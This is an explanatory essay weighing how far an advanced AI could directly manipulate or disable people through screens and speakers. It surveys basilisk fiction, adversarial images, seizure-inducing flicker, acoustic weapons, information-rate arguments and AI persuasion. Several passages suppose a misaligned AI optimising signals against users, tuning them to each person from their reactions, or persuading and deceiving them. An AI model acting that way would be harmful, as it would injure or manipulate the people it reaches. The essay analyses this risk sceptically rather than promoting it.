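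A substitute would not have to be very accurate. The training seems to have worked even though the decoders for red and green were right only 70 to 72 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50. A poorer measure might work with more practice. *Current Status of Neurofeedback for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder* describes a typical course as 165 rounds of 20 seconds a day for three days, or 2 hours and 45 minutes in total. When researchers average noisy measurements, they need four times as many if the signal is half as strong. If learning followed the same rule, which nobody has established, the course would take 11 hours, which is long for a scanner but not for a phone game.

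Behaviour is the easiest substitute to collect. Researchers have used people's answers, without brain scans, to tailor ambiguous handwritten digits to individual viewers, but the answers helped a computer choose better images and did not train anyone's brain. If a game rewarded players' behaviour instead of a hidden brain pattern, they would learn that behaviour, as they would with any reward, and would have a better chance of noticing what they were learning.

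## Arguments about the limit for an advanced AI

Nobody seems to have tested how far a capable AI could control people's brains through a screen or a loudspeaker, so the documented cases set only a lower bound. Some writers expect such an AI to find signals with far stronger effects than any known today. Others think the brain's defences, or the limits of screens and speakers, would keep it from finding much more than people already have by accident.

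### The picture that stops a brain

The best-known version of the idea is fictional. In the 1988 short story "Blit", by the British science fiction writer David Langford, computer-generated images kill anyone who sees them. Terrorists stencil the images on walls while wearing goggles that distort their own view. Langford writes in *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?*, an essay on his website Ansible, that he had been reading about flaws in pattern-recognition software and about Gödel's theorem, a result on the limits of mathematical proof. He wondered whether an image could crash the brain's pattern recognition. He calls the idea implausible and hopes it stays fictional.

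Langford wrote a sequel, *comp.basilisk FAQ*, for the journal Nature. It takes the form of an internet newsgroup's list of questions and answers, in a world where such images have leaked. The web there is text only, and many countries execute people for posting picture files. In the story, the scientist who invented the images saw the mind as a deterministic computing system, and a variant of Gödel's theorem implies that some thoughts will crash it. SF Encyclopedia mentions a similar story from 1978, Christopher Cherniak's "The Riddle of the Universe and Its Solution", in which a riddle puts people into a coma. A technology column, *TechScape*, dates Langford's sequel to 1999 and asks whether such "cognitohazards", ideas that harm whoever thinks them, might be real.

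Gödel's theorem doesn't support the fictional idea that an impossible thought could make a brain break down. It shows, roughly, that any consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that the rules can neither prove nor disprove. A system that can't settle a statement doesn't break down, and people regularly meet questions they can't answer. The nearest real event is a seizure triggered by flickering light, which happens because too many neurons fire together.

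### From epilepsy to targeted control

In *Information Hazards* (2011), a general survey of how information can do harm, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a "neuropsychological hazard" as a bad effect on the psyche that comes from the particular way human brains are built, and that a more ideal mind would not suffer. His real-world example is photosensitive epilepsy, and a footnote describes the *Pokémon* broadcast. The category is broader than direct effects and also includes knowledge that interferes with some kinds of memory.

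Elsewhere in the survey, Bostrom suggests that future "hyper-stimuli", such as highly immersive virtual reality, might be enormously addictive. He establishes that human brains have weaknesses of this kind, but doesn't estimate how strong any of these effects could become.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher who worked on the experiments with adversarial images, argued in a short talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023), that people may be open to some of the stronger manipulation that works on machines. He noted that a tiny change to a picture can make an image classifier accept almost any label the attacker wants, which shows that at least one kind of neural system can be controlled very precisely. The same changes also shift people's choices a little. He concluded that people should worry more about "manipulative superstimuli targeted at us", and said he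 "wouldn't stand a chance" against an AI that could generate video, audio and text live from his online history.

The reported effect on people was small, a bias of 2 to 3 per cent. Image changes of the same size as those shown to people can make a classifier confidently wrong (Google DeepMind, 2024). An attacker can usually inspect every connection in a classifier and calculate how each pixel affects its output, but nobody has that access to a brain. Better models of human vision would bring the effect on people closer to the effect on classifiers. Gaziv's team has already produced much larger effects on people, though with image changes that viewers could probably see.

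The effects Sohl-Dickstein fears also differ from those his experiments measured. He worries about becoming addicted or outraged, or buying whatever soda an AI recommends. In his experiments, changes to pictures slightly biased people's choice of which of two looked more cat-like. This is weak evidence that similar changes could alter what a person wants.

### Unknown weaknesses

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity. They say nobody knows whether such an AI could hack human brains, and their main argument doesn't depend on that ability.

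They do think that a better understanding of the brain exposes weaknesses that people would otherwise find only by unlikely accident. *A New Way to Discover Optical Illusions*, an online supplement to the book, gives examples. Around 2017, a researcher designed the "curvature blindness" illusion from first principles. An "expanding black hole" published in 2022 widens viewers' pupils noticeably more than an ordinary dark target does, as if the viewers were about to enter a dark place. Other displays tire some of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, so people see colours no physical object could show them.

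These illusions are good evidence that knowledge of vision leads to new effects, but much weaker evidence that it leads to powerful ones. Slightly widening a viewer's pupils or showing them an impossible blue does not let the designer control what they do next, and both effects pass quickly. If decades of research had found a display that disabled healthy viewers, it would have been the obvious example to include.

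Some people who discuss AI risk on internet forums argue that so much information passes from the eye into the brain that a sufficiently powerful AI could find a sequence of images that takes over a person's behaviour, stays in control, and makes the person spread the images to others. They see advertising, cults and hypnosis as weaker versions of the same thing.

Sceptics reply that neither cults nor hypnosis resembles a picture that takes effect as soon as someone sees it. Cults control most of what their members see and hear for long periods, and adjust to how each member behaves. A hypnotised person has to understand the instructions, has usually agreed to follow them, and returns to normal without help.

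Sceptics also draw the opposite lesson from adversarial images. Changes that fool many different classifiers tend to look meaningful to people, which suggests that they exploit features any good visual system relies on. If so, an image that affected most people would work by looking like something rather than by triggering an accidental flaw in the brain. Gaziv's results fit this, since the pictures that made people answer "frog" seem to have contained recognisable parts of a frog. But flicker can cause a seizure without looking like anything, so the argument doesn't cover every direct effect.

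Self-spreading images would also have to be copied accurately. A rumour survives careless retelling, but someone who had seen a complicated pattern of flashes could not reproduce it by hand or voice well enough to affect anyone else. This would make spreading very difficult without computers, but a victim with a phone could pass the pattern on by pressing "share".

### Why the limit might be high

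Human senses evolved without anyone computing signals to exploit them. A weakness that nothing in nature triggers does no harm, so natural selection would not have removed it. Selection can even leave a weakness that nature does trigger. For example, some baboons jerk and fall when sunlight flashes through leaves. This explains why a weakness could have survived, but it doesn't show that a particular one exists. Selection has also probably produced some general protection, because an animal that collapsed at every unusual light would not have lived long.

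Films, games and music also cover only a small part of what screens and speakers can produce. Few people had seen anything like the *Pokémon* explosion before it aired in 1997. But nearly all possible images look like the snow on an untuned television, and the brain probably responds to one of these much as it does to another, so the huge number of possible images is weak evidence for a wide range of effects. The limit depends on how many kinds of signal have distinct effects, which nobody has estimated well.

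Hidden susceptibility is the best supported of these arguments, because it has already caused harm, in the *Pokémon* broadcast. Doctors cannot test for a susceptibility that nobody has discovered. But the known examples affect small minorities. A hidden weakness shared by nearly everyone would be harder to overlook, since one accidental trigger would affect a whole audience at once.

An AI could also search for effective signals much faster than a laboratory. It could use brain models to score signals before showing them to anyone, then correct its choices from each person's reactions. Someone who watches 15-second videos for two hours a day sees 480 of them, which is close to the roughly 500 answers Wei's team needed to tune a model to one person. A service with a million such users would get 480 million reactions a day, although a swipe or a pause contains less information than a deliberate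 answer.

Such a search works well when a partial success shows where to look next, which is how Ponce's team could evolve images for monkey neurons. A picture like Langford's does nothing until it is exactly right, so there would be no partial successes to guide the search.

A brain model would help to find a picture that triggers an abnormal brain state only if the model reproduced the weakness that the picture exploits. Today's models are trained mostly on data from healthy people looking at ordinary photographs and films, so they have no examples of abnormal states. They seem better suited to effects that come in degrees, such as arousal, attention or discomfort. An AI that understood neurons well enough to predict abnormal states from biology would not need such examples, but it is hard to say how far off such an AI is or what it would find.

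### What a clean record can rule out

People have watched screens for decades, and apart from the occasional seizure nothing dramatic seems to have happened to them. A simple calculation shows how much reassurance this gives. Suppose a fraction *p* of people would suffer some effect from what they watch. The chance that none of *N* independent people suffers it is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With 95 per cent confidence, a clean record rules out any *p* that would make this chance smaller than 0.05. The borderline case is

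(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *N* ≈ 3/*N*

If 7 million children watch an ordinary cartoon and none has a seizure, the seizure rate is probably below 3 in 7 million, or about 1 in 2.3 million. If the same children watch the *Pokémon* explosion the following week and between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000 of them has a seizure, the rate is at least 230 times that limit. The first calculation was correct, but it applied only to cartoons like the one the children had already seen.

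The gap could be much larger if someone chose the content deliberately. Suppose a library holds a billion video clips, one of which disables everyone who sees it. If a million people each watched 100 clips at random, the dangerous clip would be viewed 0.1 times on average, and there would be a 90 per cent chance that nobody saw it. In that case, the viewers could correctly conclude that random viewing on this scale harms fewer than 3 people in a million, but a sender who had found the clip could still show it to all of them.

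If there is no record of light or sound causing harm, people probably don't come across harmful signals often by chance, but this puts no limit on how harmful the worst signal could be. The record also has to be complete to show that such encounters are rare, and isolated seizures are easy to miss.

Past experience still provides some evidence, because people have watched a fairly varied sample of signals, such as fireworks, nightclub strobes, static, abstract films and faulty monitors. If signals that disabled most viewers were common, or similar to anything people already make, someone would almost certainly have found one by accident. An optimiser would therefore have to look for something rare.

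### Why the limit might be low

The brain dampens its responses to strong and repeated signals. Gain control limits the response to high contrast, and the startle reflex weakens with repetition. Even images computed to activate particular neurons in monkeys made those neurons only about 40 per cent more active than natural images did.

Gain control and adaptation make it harder to drive a healthy brain with more of the same signal, but they don't rule out a signal that avoids or uses them. In photosensitive patients, gain control fails for some patterns. Adaptation can also be the way a signal has a lasting effect, as it probably is in the McCollough effect.

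Differences between people are another obstacle, though they seem to make it much harder to produce a particular thought or feeling than to produce a crude effect in many people. Two people's brain responses to the same pictures often have little in common, and different songs set off seizures in different patients with musicogenic epilepsy. A signal that works on someone might also fail when their viewing angle or mood changes. Simple effects, however, need no tailoring. Nearly every healthy volunteer sees patterns in a 10 Hz flicker, presumably because early visual areas are laid out in much the same way in everyone.

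Ordinary devices can produce only some signals, but these include the ones known to be dangerous. A screen that shows 60 frames a second needs at least one light frame and one dark frame for each flicker cycle, so it can't flicker faster than 30 Hz or reproduce the 40 Hz light used in the Alzheimer's trials. It can easily produce flicker from 10 to 20 Hz, the range most likely to cause seizures. Screens are also dimmer than laboratory strobes, but an ordinary monitor was enough to cause hallucinations.

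People can look away, switch off the sound or leave the room. This protects them well against anything slow and unpleasant, but poorly against a seizure that begins within seconds and not at all against an effect they don't notice. The office workers of the 1980s whose monitors made paper look pink had no reason to look away from their work. A signal hidden in something people want to watch for hours must also stay far below the brightness, flicker and loudness that the hardware can produce.

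Each of these obstacles has known exceptions, so none of them sets an upper bound.

### Attempts to make weapons of sound and light

Military research on acoustic weapons is a rare case of people trying to disable others with a signal. In the 1990s, writers in some military journals claimed that infrasound, which is too low in pitch for people to hear normally, would leave a gunman retching and helpless with bowel spasms. In *Acoustic Weapons?* (1999), the physicist Jürgen Altmann searched the scientific literature and found no evidence that infrasound causes vomiting or loss of bowel control, even at 170 decibels or more. He concluded that it has no profound effect on people. People in online debates still cite infrasound at about 19 Hz as a cause of dread. Altmann's survey doesn't rule out mild unease, but it is evidence against incapacitating effects.

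Audible sound does more, mostly by hurting the ears. According to Altmann, discomfort starts at about 120 decibels and pain at about 140, a level that can permanently damage hearing within a few tenths of a second. At about 160 decibels the eardrum ruptures. Low-pitched sound, at 50 to 100 Hz, also causes intolerable sensations in the chest, but only above 150 decibels.

Distance makes these levels hard to reach. Low-pitched sound spreads in all directions and loses 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A siren built in 1941, which fitted on a small truck and put out 37 kilowatts of sound, reached 137 decibels at 30 metres. By that rule, its level at 100 metres would be about 127 decibels. Higher-pitched sound can form a beam, but at such intensities the air absorbs much more of its energy. Altmann (2001), in *Acoustic weapons*, judged that a source about a metre across could not cause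 ear pain or loss of balance beyond roughly 50 metres. Earplugs or earmuffs reduce the level by 15 to 45 decibels.

Later reviewers have mostly agreed. Article 36's *Acoustic Weapons* (2020), a discussion paper for talks on an arms treaty, says that the potential of such weapons is probably overstated and that recent analyses have disproved earlier claims.

Blinding lasers injure the eye and weaker lasers dazzle people with glare, but neither controls the brain. Altmann considered blinding lasers, which governments had recently banned, much more drastic than any acoustic weapon. *Millimetre waves, lasers, acoustics for non-lethal weapons?* (2008) extends his physical analysis to lasers. There seems to be no publicly documented weapon that reliably disables healthy people with flicker.

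The results for sound apply only partly to an AI that uses phones and headphones. The 50-metre limit is irrelevant to a speaker inside someone's ear. Infrasound's lack of effect is more informative, because it concerns sound that has already reached the body. A phone can't produce anything close to 170 decibels, so if infrasound at that level doesn't incapacitate people, a phone is very unlikely to.

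The failures of acoustic weapons programmes are good evidence against a simple sound that disables people, but weak evidence about elaborate signals fitted to one listener. The designers mainly wanted more power, and they wanted people to become helpless immediately. They had no brain models to help them search for complicated patterns, and a weapon aimed at a crowd can't adjust to each person. Some programmes also didn't publish their results, and Altmann could find no scientific publications from the US Army's work.

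### Ten million bits in, ten bits out

Some people have tried to settle the question by counting information. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. By the usual estimate, the eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so each carries about 10 bits a second on average.

Human behaviour conveys far less information, about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, presses about ten keys a second, but each letter carries only about one bit because English is so predictable.

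The capacity of the eye, which online debates have used as an upper bound on control, limits only the precision of control, meaning how many different outcomes a sender can choose between. A signal of *n* bits can select one outcome from 2ⁿ, so 10 bits can select one from 1,024. At 10 million bits per second, one second of vision would allow 2 to the power of 10 million choices, far more than any sender could use.

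The figure doesn't limit how strongly a stimulus can affect the brain. Choosing whether to start a flicker takes one bit, yet the resulting seizure can involve neurons throughout the brain, because the flicker only triggers the seizure and the brain itself supplies the activity.

The figure for behaviour measures only what people do. It leaves out what happens inside them, such as pain, hallucinations or a change of mood, so a low figure does not mean there is little to control. Even 10 bits can be important, because a single yes or no can decide whether someone transfers their savings. A low figure might even help the sender, who would have to settle only a few choices to determine what a person does.

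In a better argument from the same contrast, sceptics suggest that what people see affects their actions mainly through a short summary, such as "that looks like a dog", which leaves little room for hidden instructions in the pixels. This is plausible for deliberate actions but wrong for flinching and seizures, which need no such summary. The argument therefore suggests a limit on which states a sender could choose, but not on how badly a signal could disrupt the brain.

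### Persuasion needs its own evidence

Much of the debate about manipulation by AI concerns persuasion, and people disagree widely about that too. The online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* predicts that a powerful AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as turning against a longtime adviser after seeing apparent evidence of betrayal, but it doesn't predict that AI could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

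One contributor to the discussion *slightly super persuasion will do* doubts that superhuman persuasion will come soon. Persuading others has long helped people reproduce, so evolution may have made human minds unusually good at it. The contributor concedes that language models already write persuasive arguments. In another discussion, *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, people dispute whether the best models are already more persuasive than humans.

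Humans could be less well defended against the direct effects of unusual light than against clever talk, because their ancestors dealt with liars and flatterers all their lives but never with computer-designed flicker. The reverse is also possible, if gain control limits the brain's response to almost any light while an AI with detailed knowledge of someone's life can, given enough time, find words that influence them.

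A result about persuasion can't set a limit on the direct effects of light and sound, or vice versa. If an AI talked nine out of ten users into changing their bank, that wouldn't show how many of them a flashing image could harm. If researchers proved that no screen could directly do more than make people flinch, an AI could still deceive them in plain black text, and software that filters out dangerous flicker wouldn't stop it. Advertising and cults are poor evidence of what light and sound can do directly, since they work largely by persuasion.

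An AI might also combine the two by using a sudden noise or a frightening picture to make someone tense just before a warning appears, much as a horror film makes people blink harder at a bang. To find out whether the noise or picture added anything, researchers would have to give some people the warning alone and compare what the two groups did.
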